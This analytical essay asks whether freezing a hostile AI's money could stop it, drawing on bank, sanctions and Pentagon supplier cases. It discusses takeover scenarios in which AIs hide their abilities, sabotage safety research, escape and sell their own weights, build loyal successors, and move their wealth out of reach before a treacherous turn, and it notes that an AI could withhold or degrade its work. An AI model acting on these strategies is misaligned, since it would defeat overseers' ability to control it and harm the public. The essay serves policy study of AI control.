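Computing power is harder to replace than a payment route. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, using machines from the Dutch company ASML, and the three largest cloud providers are all American. If the Taiwanese, Dutch and American governments acted together, an AI with money in a country outside the coalition might find little worth buying. In the example where countries with 60% of the money act together, if the coalition also halved the value of the unfrozen money, the 24-month spender would keep 51% of its wealth instead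 of 64%. The 3-month spender would lose less, keeping 80% instead of 84%, because it would already have bought most of what it wanted.

China is the biggest gap in such a coalition, because it has its own chipmakers and large cloud companies. Its cooperation would probably be worth more than many smaller countries' combined. But the United States already restricts chip sales to China for competitive reasons, and it kept those controls out of the September talks on the incident channel (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reported new American curbs on AI chips around the time of the Shenzhen meeting. If the United States then asked China to cut off a Chinese company because a hostile AI secretly controlled it, Chinese officials might well suspect another trade restriction.

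## Would institutions cut off an AI they depend on?

A government can be convinced that an AI is hostile and still leave it running, because cutting it off would hurt the government's own citizens. The officials know about the danger and want to protect the public, but they expect acting to do more harm than waiting. In Thompson's zinc game, people punish a theft only if doing so leaves them better off than letting it stand, and punishing an AI that does a lot of useful work can leave them much worse off.

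No government has yet faced this choice with an AI, but several have faced it with a bank or a supplier.

### HSBC in 2012

According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *HSBC Holdings Plc. and HSBC Bank USA N.A. Admit to Anti-Money Laundering*, drug traffickers laundered at least $881 million through the American subsidiary of HSBC, a British bank that is one of the largest in the world. The group also processed about $660 million in banned payments for customers in sanctioned countries such as Iran and Sudan, sometimes by leaving the customers' names out of payment messages.

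On 11 December 2012, HSBC agreed to forfeit $1.256 billion and pay $665 million in civil penalties. Prosecutors filed four criminal charges but agreed to defer prosecution for five years if the bank kept to the terms. HSBC admitted the facts without pleading guilty.

*Too Big to Jail* (2016), a report by Republican staff of the House Financial Services Committee, used internal Treasury emails to work out why HSBC avoided a conviction. By September 2012, the Justice Department's money-laundering section had recommended prosecuting the bank. On 10 September, the British finance minister, George Osborne, wrote to the chairman of the Federal Reserve that prosecuting a bank like HSBC could spread financial trouble, particularly in Europe and Asia. A guilty plea would have forced an American regulator to consider a hearing on HSBC's US banking charter. On a call on 11 September, British regulators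 said that even a threat to the charter could cause a "global financial disaster".

On 7 November, Attorney General Eric Holder offered HSBC the deferred prosecution on a take-it-or-leave-it basis and gave it a week to accept. HSBC negotiated for almost four weeks past the deadline and got softer terms. In the first draft, a failing score on compliance cancelled an executive's whole bonus for the year. In the final version, a failing score "could" cancel the bonus, and the rule covered only senior executives.

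Republican staff wrote this account about a Democratic administration in an election year, and the committee did not formally adopt it. The emails also record what Treasury officials heard about the Justice Department's thinking, not the department's own deliberations. But the main claim is probably right. Holder told the Senate in March 2013 that the size of some banks made them difficult to prosecute, though he said two months later that banks were "not too big to jail".

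It is much less clear that the fear was justified. When the Justice Department asked the Treasury what a criminal case would do to the financial system, the Treasury said it couldn't give a meaningful assessment. Officials facing a hostile AI might know no more about how much damage a shutdown would do, and a vague fear of disaster can be harder to argue against than a specific estimate.

HSBC was also a less urgent problem than a hostile AI would be. Most of the misconduct was over, and the bank had replaced almost all its senior management. Prosecutors were deciding how to punish the bank, so leniency did not allow an ongoing attack to continue.

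### Rusal in 2018

On 6 April 2018, the US Treasury sanctioned the Russian businessman Oleg Deripaska and several companies he owned or controlled, including Rusal, which produced about 6% of the world's aluminium. By 19 April, the price of aluminium had risen more than 30% since the start of the month, to as much as $2,718 a tonne, according to Mining Weekly's *Sanctions fallout upends metals as aluminum, nickel burst higher* (2018). An analyst quoted in Business Recorder's *Aluminium hits near 7-year peak; nickel rallies to 3-year top* (2018) expected a shortage of about 5 million tonnes outside China if nobody could use Rusal's metal. Chinese exports would have covered only about a third of that shortage.

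The U.S. Treasury (2018) later told Congress that Rusal's subsidiaries in countries including the United States, Ireland, Sweden and Jamaica had faced imminent closure. It prevented the closures by issuing general licences, which let anyone carry out certain transactions that the sanctions would otherwise forbid. On 23 April, 17 days after the sanctions began, it gave companies until 23 October to wind down their business with Rusal. Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin cited the "impact on our partners and allies", as quoted in CM Trade Law's *RUSAL receives extended general license from OFAC* (2018).

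The US Treasury extended the October deadline too, first to 12 November and then to 12 December, according to AlCircle's *U.S Treasury further extends wind-down period for Rusal to December 12* (2018). Lester's *OFAC further extends EN+, RUSAL & EuroSibEnergo licences* (2019) reports that the last extension ran to 28 January 2019.

Meanwhile, the Treasury negotiated with Rusal and its parent company, En+, for eight months. Deripaska had to cut his stake in En+ from about 70% to 44.95%, and he could vote no more than 35% of its shares. He received no cash for the shares he gave up. Most of the directors had to be independent of him, and the companies had to certify every month that they were keeping to the terms. The Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC, removed the companies from the sanctions list on 27 January 2019 (OFAC, 2019) but kept Deripaska on it.

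Other governments had pushed for this result. Ireland lobbied to protect 600 jobs at a plant that made a third of Europe's alumina, which smelters turn into aluminium, according to The Moscow Times' *US to lift sanctions from aluminium giant Rusal*. After the Treasury announced the deal, the price of aluminium fell to $1,911 a tonne.

The Treasury says it always aimed to separate Deripaska from the companies, and by that standard the sanctions worked. A government could try the same with an AI's front company by keeping the business open and replacing whoever controls it. This would be fairly easy if the AI only owned a warehouse through a nominee. Rusal's smelters could run without Deripaska, but if the AI also did most of its company's work, there might be little left to save once the AI was gone.

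### Gazprombank from 2022 to 2024

Europe's need for Russian gas protected one bank for much longer. In March 2022, soon after Russia invaded Ukraine, the EU cut seven Russian banks off from SWIFT, the messaging system that banks use for international payments. It did not cut off Gazprombank, which handled payments for gas. Russia had supplied about 45% of the EU's gas imports the year before.

Russia then used this dependence to pressure European buyers. It required them to open accounts at Gazprombank, which would convert their euros into rubles. In April it stopped supplying Poland and Bulgaria because they refused.

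In 2022 the United States limited Gazprombank's ability to raise money, but it did not impose full blocking sanctions until 21 November 2024, almost 33 months after Russia invaded Ukraine. By then, Russia's share of the EU's gas imports had fallen to about a fifth. Turkey and Hungary, which still relied on Russian gas, soon obtained exemptions. A separate American licence allowed energy payments through other sanctioned Russian banks from February 2022 until March 2025.

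| Case | What officials feared | How it ended | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| HSBC | A financial crisis | Fines and supervision, no conviction | 14 weeks from the first talk of a guilty plea |
| Rusal | An aluminium shortage | New terms of ownership, sanctions lifted | Nearly 10 months |
| Gazprombank | A gas shortage | Full US sanctions, with some exemptions | Almost 33 months |

Officials usually delayed or made exemptions first, then negotiated. They fully cut off only Gazprombank, after most European buyers had found other gas. Dependence was unusually strong in these cases, so they don't show how often it prevents action. Governments froze Russia's central bank reserves within four days, though even then they exempted energy payments.

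If institutions took 33 months to cut off an AI after recognising it, an AI with an average conversion time of 24 months would convert 75% of its remaining money in that time. Exemptions can also reduce *f*, the frozen share. If officials exempted half of the AI's unspent money to keep its businesses running, and froze 90% of the rest, *f* would be 45%, the same as if they had failed to trace half of the money.

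### How long the Pentagon took to replace Claude

The best evidence on how quickly a government can drop an AI supplier comes from the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic wanted its contract to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon wanted to use the models for any lawful purpose. Before the break, an official told Axios that dropping the company would require an "orderly replacement" (*Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*, 2026).

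On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered the whole government to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon moved to label the company a national security risk. Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026) valued the military contract at up to $200 million. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth allowed six months to transfer the work to another provider, according to Bloomberg's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026).

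The military reportedly kept using Claude in its operations in Iran (Ticong, *Pentagon Used Anthropic’s Claude in Iran War Despite Federal Ban*, 2026). In mid-March, the Pentagon's chief AI officer said it would take more than a month just to start moving those operations to something else (Bloomberg, *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says*, 2026).

A Pentagon memo of 6 March gave commanders 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. CBS News reported that the order covered systems for nuclear weapons, missile defence and cyber warfare. The memo allowed exemptions for critical work where "no viable alternative exists" (Reuters, *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says*, 2026). On 2 April, a nearly identical memo restarted the 180 days. Breaking Defense (2026) calculated that the deadline had moved from 27 August to 2 September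 and then to 29 September.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, told reporters that about 90% of the work had moved by 10 September (Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He said that the work on Maven, a military intelligence system built by the contractor Palantir, had moved months earlier. In October, Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said that Claude had already been replaced, with no effect on operations (Stan (2026), in *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*).

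It took about six and a half months to replace most of one supplier's models. In that time, an AI with an average conversion time of 3 months would convert nearly 90% of its remaining money, and one with an average of 24 months would convert about 24%.

Both men had reasons to make the change sound easy. Michael was defending the Pentagon's decision while Anthropic challenged it in court, and Sankar's company sells to the Pentagon. In August, a California judge called the supply chain risk designation "unlawful retaliation" and found that the products posed no meaningful threat to national security (Kelley, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, 2026). A federal appeals court upheld the designation a month later (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). The Pentagon kept moving its work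 in the meantime.

The dispute was about contract terms, and the Pentagon doesn't seem to have believed that Claude was hostile, since it kept using the model in a war. Hegseth chose the six-month period to allow an orderly handover, so an emergency cutoff could be much faster.

Some companies moved faster. Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic* reports that within days of the ban, ten defence start-ups backed by one investment firm had stopped using Claude for defence work and begun to replace it. They stopped before looking for a substitute, because they cared more about keeping their military contracts than about a few weeks of inconvenience. The Pentagon looked for a substitute before it stopped.

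Replacing a model may get harder as organisations give AI more to do. One official told Vincent that the military's general AI platform, GenAI.mil, didn't let users build agents or connect the AI to their email. People can switch from one chatbot to another quite easily, but if agents handle an organisation's payments, purchasing and correspondence, the organisation has to rebuild and test many connections before it can switch them off. If people hand over more of this work each year, shutting an AI down could keep getting harder for a long time before any AI does anything hostile.

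If a bank's fraud monitoring ran on the same model as the hostile AI, switching off the model would also stop the monitoring, just when the bank needed it to trace the money.

### Replace first or stop first?

Suppose a country would lose $10 billion for each month it went without an AI or a working substitute, and a substitute would take six months to find. Shutting the AI down immediately would cost $60 billion. Finding the substitute first would avoid most of that cost, but it would give the AI six more months, long enough for a 3-month spender to convert most of its remaining money. If a tested substitute could be ready within a month, the shutdown would cost at most $10 billion, and officials would have much less reason to wait.

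Preparation therefore matters a lot. Michael called it a mistake that the Pentagon had been "solely reliant on one model", whoever made it. His reason was that a supplier might fall behind its rivals, but having several suppliers would also make it easier to drop a hostile AI.

Officials could also freeze the AI's money at once and replace its services gradually. Few people depend on a front company's savings, so the freeze would cause little disruption by itself. But the AI would notice that its payments had stopped while it was still running inside systems that people needed. It could threaten to stop working, much as Russia stopped supplying gas to Poland and Bulgaria, or do its work badly on purpose. Freezing the money first is much safer if the AI can't do much damage through the services it provides.

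### Why dependence might matter less for AI

Defenders of the money-as-claim argument can point out that institutions can stop using one model without giving up AI altogether. The Pentagon moved its work to competitors' models, and Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude. Smaller companies wanted the work too. *Pentagon's ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals* (Stone, 2026) reports that generals were calling little-known defence start-ups within six weeks of the ban.

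Competitors may also replace an AI faster than they could replace aluminium or gas. New smelters and pipelines take years to build. If a government switched off a widely used model, the same chips could run a different one, although the companies would have to agree on terms or be ordered to cooperate.

Changing supplier helps only if the new model is safer. AISI's reruns of the Mythos 5 incident suggest that different models can share the same fault. If officials concluded that all the leading models shared a dangerous flaw, they would have to go back to older models or do without advanced AI, and either would be far more disruptive than changing supplier.

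People would also accept more disruption if their survival were threatened. Nobody thought that HSBC or Rusal might take control of the United States. In early 2020, governments across much of the world closed schools and businesses within weeks because they feared a virus, accepting disruption they would normally have considered unthinkable.

Officials are more likely to shut down an AI they depend on if they expect it to do great damage. Suppose a shutdown would cost $50 billion. If the worst they expect from the AI is $100 billion in damage, a shutdown is worthwhile only if they think the chance of that damage is above 50%. If they expect a takeover that would cost at least $10 trillion, any chance above 0.5% is enough. Officials who feared a takeover could therefore act on quite weak evidence, even if they depended heavily on the AI. Those who thought they were dealing with a faulty product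 would probably grant an extension.

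## In which AI scenarios does the argument decide the matter?

Officials who fear a takeover have good reason to act early, but freezing the AI's money helps only if the AI still needs money it hasn't spent. Writers on AI risk describe several ways an AI could gain power. The role of money varies a lot between them, depending on whether the AI has to hold wealth for long, when institutions recognise it as hostile, what it buys, and who could still stop it.

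Nobody wrote these scenarios to test the money-as-claim argument, so the verdicts below involve some judgement.

| Scenario | Key assumption | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| An escaped AI saves up for years | It needs far more than it starts with, and keeps its savings in ordinary investments | Decisive |
| An escaped AI sells copies of itself | Somebody will pay for a stolen model | Partial |
| A trusted AI works covertly inside a company | The company pays for everything the AI needs | Irrelevant |
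| An AI takes over quickly | It needs only a few purchases | Irrelevant |
| People gradually lose influence | No AI ever becomes openly hostile | Irrelevant |
| AIs own property lawfully | They would lose more by fighting than they could win | Partial |

### An escaped AI that starts with little

In a simple takeover story, a company called Alpha spends a trillion dollars building an AI called Alice. Alice copies itself onto the internet, outcompetes Alpha because it can ignore the costs of keeping an AI safe, and ends up controlling the world. Xu and Shulman (2021) argue in *Rogue AGI Embodies Valuable Intellectual Property* that this story has a gap, because Alpha would start with between a hundred and a million times as many resources as Alice.

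They compare Alice to a rogue employee of a trillion-dollar hedge fund who has $100 million, a ten-thousandth of the fund. Even if unethical methods made the employee's money grow twice as fast as the fund's, catching up would take 13 years. A commenter, Hoagy, pointed out that the 13-year figure holds only if the employee's fortune doubles relative to the fund's every year. If the fund earned 5% a year and the employee 10%, catching up would take about 190 years.

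The money-as-claim argument is decisive against an AI that has to grow like this. With a 12-month median delay before recognition, the chance of going unrecognised for 13 years is about one in 10,000. That estimate is too low for an AI that earns its money lawfully and gives nobody a reason to suspect it, but its savings would still spend many years in accounts and shares that institutions could freeze.

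Cryptocurrency would help an escaped AI somewhat. As Marino and Juels explain, anyone with a pair of cryptographic keys can get an address to hold tokens, and can have many of them without giving a real identity. Alice could therefore save without a bank or a human nominee. It would still need a way to multiply its money thousands of times, and most businesses that grow that much need customers, suppliers and bank accounts.

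Xu and Shulman's main point is that the employee's bank balance is a poor measure of what the employee has taken. An employee who knows the fund's secret trading strategies could sell them to a rival, and might take closer to 10% of the fund's value than 0.01%. Alice has something similar to sell, a copy of its own weights, which are the numbers that make up the trained model.

Suppose a rival company, Beta, wants to enter Alpha's market. Xu and Shulman assume that a monopoly on Alice would be worth one to three times the trillion dollars it cost to train, that competition would halve the profits, and that Beta would expect 10–50% of the market. They conclude that the weights would be worth between $50 billion and $1.5 trillion to Beta. Their assumptions give a maximum of only $750 billion, but that would still be an enormous sum for an AI that had just escaped with nothing.

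The true price could be much lower. Another commenter, Ben Pace, noted that two competitors can undercut each other until little profit remains. The weights would also be worth less if several companies had similar models, as the Pentagon's fairly quick replacement of Claude suggests they might.

No bank can freeze the weights, since they aren't a claim on anyone. But if Beta paid Alice in dollars, Alice would hold an ordinary claim again. Beta could pay in computing power instead, but then Alice would depend on Beta to keep the machines running. Beta might also report the sale, unless Beta was in a country that tolerated such sales. The money-as-claim argument is therefore partly right in this case. Dependence on others limits what Alice can do with the proceeds, but Alice needs only one willing buyer and much less time.

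Other commenters rejected the comparison of resources. Donald Hobson argued that an AI could sabotage a richer opponent, or redirect money that nominally belonged to someone else. Hobson added that it might even win with a scientific insight and common laboratory equipment. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, pointed to Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso de Albuquerque, who each conquered far larger populations with small forces. Kokotajlo thought three such conquerors from one small region in one generation were too many to be a coincidence.

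If these arguments are right, taking away an AI's money might not matter much. The historical argument would be more convincing with a count of the expeditions that failed, and Hobson assumes an AI so persuasive that a single message could misdirect a country's nuclear weapons. But the weaker claim that an AI can sometimes use other people's resources without owning them seems right.

### A trusted AI inside a company

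Kokotajlo later co-wrote *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), a scenario in which an AI does this on a very large scale. In the scenario, a model called Agent-4 does most of the research at OpenBrain, a fictional American company. By September 2027, OpenBrain is running 300,000 copies of the model at about 50 times human thinking speed.

Agent-4 is misaligned, but it doesn't try to escape because, as long as OpenBrain trusts it, it gets more responsibility and the chance to design its successor, Agent-5. It plans to make Agent-5 loyal to Agent-4 rather than to OpenBrain.

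Agent-4 doesn't need any money of its own, because OpenBrain provides the computers, electricity and staff it uses. OpenBrain takes in $35 billion of revenue in 2026 and spends $40 billion on computing. An investigator looking for Agent-4's money would find only OpenBrain's accounts.

People do become suspicious. An older model, Agent-3, finds that Agent-4 gets better at some safety research when researchers add random noise to it, as if it had been using some of its ability to sabotage the work. Tools that partly read Agent-4's internal activity also suggest that it often thinks about deception and AI takeover. But each sign could have an innocent explanation, and the tools are known to give false alarms.

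The safety team wants to stop using Agent-4 until they know more. Company leaders hesitate because a Chinese competitor is only two months behind. In October, someone leaks the team's memo to the *New York Times*, and the government sets up a joint oversight committee with the company. In one of the scenario's two endings, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4.

Some researchers have worked out that Agent-4 is hostile, but the committee that could stop it remains unconvinced, so the recognition needed for a freeze hasn't happened. The problem is partly that OpenBrain depends on Agent-4 and partly something close to capture, since Agent-4 also runs the company's cybersecurity.

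The money-as-claim argument is irrelevant here because a freeze would need the same decision as a shutdown. If the committee were willing to stop Agent-4, it could switch off the computers, which would be much more direct than cutting off OpenBrain's money. In the other ending, which starts from the same point, the company slows down and humans stay in control. Money would matter again only if Agent-4 had already moved some of it outside OpenBrain to pay for copies that the committee couldn't switch off.

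Waiting would make a shutdown much more disruptive. In the AI 2027 scenario, AI has automated most of the economy by about 2029, according to *Introducing AI 2027*, a summary on Astral Codex Ten, the blog of one of the scenario's authors. Freezing the companies AI ran would then affect almost everyone.

Kokotajlo and colleagues drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and feedback from more than 100 people, but they wrote a story about an invented company, and we can't use it to estimate how likely such a vote would be. The story's account of why officials might hesitate is quite believable, though, because real officials have hesitated over HSBC, Rusal and Gazprombank for similar reasons.

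### A rapid takeover

In a 2025 book, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two researchers who want to halt the development of superhuman AI, tell a faster story about an AI called Sable. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* quotes some of the main steps. Sable's developer, Galvanic, runs it on 200,000 processors for 16 hours to work on mathematics problems. A human would need at least 14,000 years to think as many thoughts.

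Sable uses some of this time to plan. It solves a few of the problems but not the Riemann hypothesis, which was still open when the book came out, because solving it would attract too much attention. It later breaks into Galvanic's systems and replaces the weights of a smaller model with ones it prefers. It also builds a version of itself that specialises in biomedicine, and a global pandemic follows.

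An AI like this might need money for only a short time, perhaps to rent computers or order laboratory supplies. If it can make all its purchases in two weeks, and the median delay before institutions recognise it is 12 months, the chance that they recognise it in time is under 3%. Even with a median of two months, the chance would be about 15%. A later freeze would take away money the AI no longer needed, and officials would already be dealing with a pandemic.

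This verdict depends on what the AI has to buy. If it needed equipment that took six months to arrive, institutions that take a median of 12 months to recognise a hostile AI would have a 29% chance of doing so before delivery, and could then cancel the order. Sellers who check their customers could also stop a purchase without knowing that the buyer was an AI. These checks would be more useful against a rapid takeover than better powers to freeze accounts.

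People disagree about whether AI could improve that fast. Guive gives a 5–10% chance of a "software intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves its own software without more chips. The argument is that past progress relied on more chips and more outside data, and neither would grow much during a sudden explosion. Guive last revised this estimate in early January 2026, so it predates the progress AI made later that year.

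### Gradual loss of human influence

Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose control without any AI seizing it. Companies replace workers with AI because it's cheaper, and governments do the same with officials and soldiers. Each decision can be sensible on its own. But governments have listened to people partly because they needed people's work, taxes and cooperation, and this need shrinks as AI replaces people.

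The changes can reinforce each other. If companies need fewer workers, workers have less money and less power to strike, so companies find it easier to lobby for rules that suit AI-run businesses. Those businesses then grow faster. People might keep the right to vote but gradually lose influence over what happens.

A freeze can't help here because there is no enemy whose accounts anyone could freeze. Banks and courts work as they should, and every payment is lawful. In the two-rate model, λ is zero. Governments could still respond with taxes, ownership rules or limits on automation, but they would need a reason other than a hostile AI, and they would have to act while voters still had enough influence to make them do so.

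Money could also become more powerful during such a change. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* argues that when machines can replace workers, anyone with enough money can buy results that used to depend on persuading talented people to help. States and companies would also lose their main incentive to care about people, so someone without savings would have very little power.

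The savings people do have are claims too. A pension is worth something only while the institutions behind it keep paying. If AIs came to run those institutions, people would have to worry about whether the AIs would honour people's claims. Some writers think this would depend on whether AIs have property of their own.

### AIs that own property lawfully

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that the law should let advanced AIs make contracts, hold property and sue people who wrong them. Their reason is human safety, and they don't assume that AIs have feelings. They are also two of the three scholars behind the proposal for AI-run companies.

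They start with what an AI can expect under current law. Its developer owns it and will probably shut it down or retrain it if its goals turn out to differ from the developer's. The AI therefore has little to lose, so threatening it with further punishment would deter it almost not at all. Both sides are in a prisoner's dilemma: each does better by attacking, no matter what the other does, although both would prefer peace to mutual attack.

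A promise of peace wouldn't solve this, because if one side broke it, nobody would be left to enforce it. Salib and Goldstein think small contracts would work better. For example, people might give an AI some computing power in return for a cancer treatment. A court can enforce a deal of that size, and thousands of them would give both sides a future income that a war would destroy. An AI would then prefer to cooperate as long as it expected humans to do the same.

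They give the example of a war that would destroy 20% of all resources and that each side has a 50% chance of winning. Each side would get 40% of the resources on average by fighting, so both would do better with an even split. But if the AI had a 90% chance of winning, it would get 72% on average by fighting and would accept peace only if it got more than that.

Peace also depends on humans having something to sell. Salib and Goldstein point out that an AI can gain from hiring people even if it is better than them at everything, as long as its own time or equipment is more valuable elsewhere. An AI that was short of chips might pay people to maintain its servers, since people don't need advanced chips to live. But if it were short of energy, it might prefer to take the energy that people need.

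Rights would make little difference to an AI too weak to threaten anyone, or to one strong enough to win while losing almost nothing. They matter for AIs in between, but such an AI could use its lawful income to become unstoppable and then attack. Salib and Goldstein would therefore forbid AIs from improving themselves without human oversight and from investing in weapons or political influence. The penalty would depend on how much the violation helped the AI become unstoppable. Somebody would still have to notice the violation, so the problem of delay remains.

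Guive Assadi wants AIs to have property for a different reason, which doesn't depend on AIs needing human workers. He argues that even if people lived entirely off their investments, AIs would leave those investments alone because each AI would worry that its own property could be taken next. In the AXRP podcast interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, he says that after the Bolsheviks confiscated most land and factories in Russia, industrial output fell by about 80% and the grain harvest by about 40%. War contributed to that collapse, but the example still shows how much a strong group can lose by taking everything.

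The interviewer, Daniel Filan, asked why AIs couldn't make an exception for people. If humans do no useful work and every AI does some, a rule that only useless owners lose their property would threaten no working AI. Guive replied that today's best AIs will also become obsolete and will want to keep what they have saved. Weaker AIs might therefore refuse to work for stronger ones that had robbed humans, or demand higher wages for the extra risk.

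Yudkowsky and Soares think that AIs could easily exclude humans from their property rules. In *Won’t AIs need the rule of law?*, an online supplement to their book, they note that people who see a farmer take eggs from a hen don't conclude that the farmer is a thief. In the same way, AIs could respect each other's property and ignore ours. They might also be able to inspect each other's minds for honesty, or jointly build a new AI that they all trusted. Humans couldn't take part in such deals because they couldn't tell a trustworthy design from a trap. A single dominant AI wouldn't need property rules.

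Guive answers that AIs will probably coordinate better than people but not perfectly. Neural networks are hard to understand even from the inside, and an AI that helps build a shared enforcer could hide a back door in it. Differences in ability also don't have to lead to theft. Amazon is much more sophisticated than someone selling ice cream on a beach, but it doesn't take the seller's stock.

That comparison is less reassuring than it sounds, because human courts protect both Amazon and the ice cream seller. The line between humans and AIs would also be very easy to draw. Filan raised a similar objection to the argument about the fear of being next. Many people who expect AI to overtake humanity still eat pigs, though by Guive's logic they should worry about the example this sets. Guive answered that most people have never thought about this, but AIs certainly will.

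Guive accepts that the money-as-claim argument fails if a single AI pulls far ahead, and that it works best if many kinds of AI join the economy slowly. In the slow case, an AI with a large balance at a human bank has a strong reason to keep that bank working and to stay on good terms with it. But that incentive wouldn't restrain an AI that expects to win outright. Thompson offers a more hopeful result, that even a misaligned superintelligence would often stop short of taking everything, but people could still lose a great deal.

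### How the threat of confiscation changes behaviour

How much an AI would lose by turning hostile depends on how it holds its wealth. Suppose an AI has $10 billion, and institutions would freeze 90% of its claims and recover 10% of its other assets. If it holds only claims, it would lose $9 billion. If it has converted half of its claims into other assets, it would lose $5 billion, and if it has converted nine tenths, $1.8 billion.

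Suppose the AI expects to gain $4 billion from a hostile plan, before counting these losses. It would be better off staying peaceful if it held more than 37.5% of its wealth in claims, and better off carrying out the plan if it held less. An AI planning a treacherous turn could anticipate this and convert its money first. With an average conversion time of 3 months, it could get below 37.5% in about three months. With an average of 24 months, it would need almost two years.

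Russia took a similar precaution before 2022 by buying gold and yuan, but governments could still freeze nearly half of its reserves because it had kept them in currencies it might need. An AI might also keep money in banks if its business needed it there, so lawful trade can be better than the threat of a freeze alone at keeping wealth where it can be frozen.

The threat can also affect an AI that has no hostile plans. Suppose it can earn 7% a year on shares, or nothing on average on bitcoin that no firm controls. If it thinks there is a 2% chance each year that a government will wrongly take 90% of its shares, it still expects to earn about 5% a year on them. If it thinks the chance is 10%, it expects to lose about 2% a year and would do better with bitcoin. Governments that seized AIs' property too readily would therefore push peaceful AIs to hide their wealth as well, making hostile ones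 harder to pick out.

This creates a problem for Salib and Goldstein. They argue that granting AIs rights early is fairly safe, because people would unite to override those rights after a frightening attack by an AI. That is probably true. But an AI that had done nothing wrong might expect to lose its property along with the attacker, especially if people found it hard to tell the two apart. The more it expected this, the less reason it would have to keep its savings in a human bank.

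Clear limits on confiscation could reduce the problem. If a court could take an AI's property only after finding that this particular AI had broken the law, peaceful AIs would have less to fear from an attack by another one. *Consider granting AIs freedom* adds that an AI that fears being shut down has a reason to hide its real goals, while one with legal protection could negotiate openly. Protection might then also make some misaligned AIs easier to recognise. But a patient, hostile AI could still pretend to negotiate openly, and it would benefit from any delay while a court examined the evidence. Governments could let banks freeze accounts quickly on suspicion but require much stronger evidence before anyone took the money permanently.
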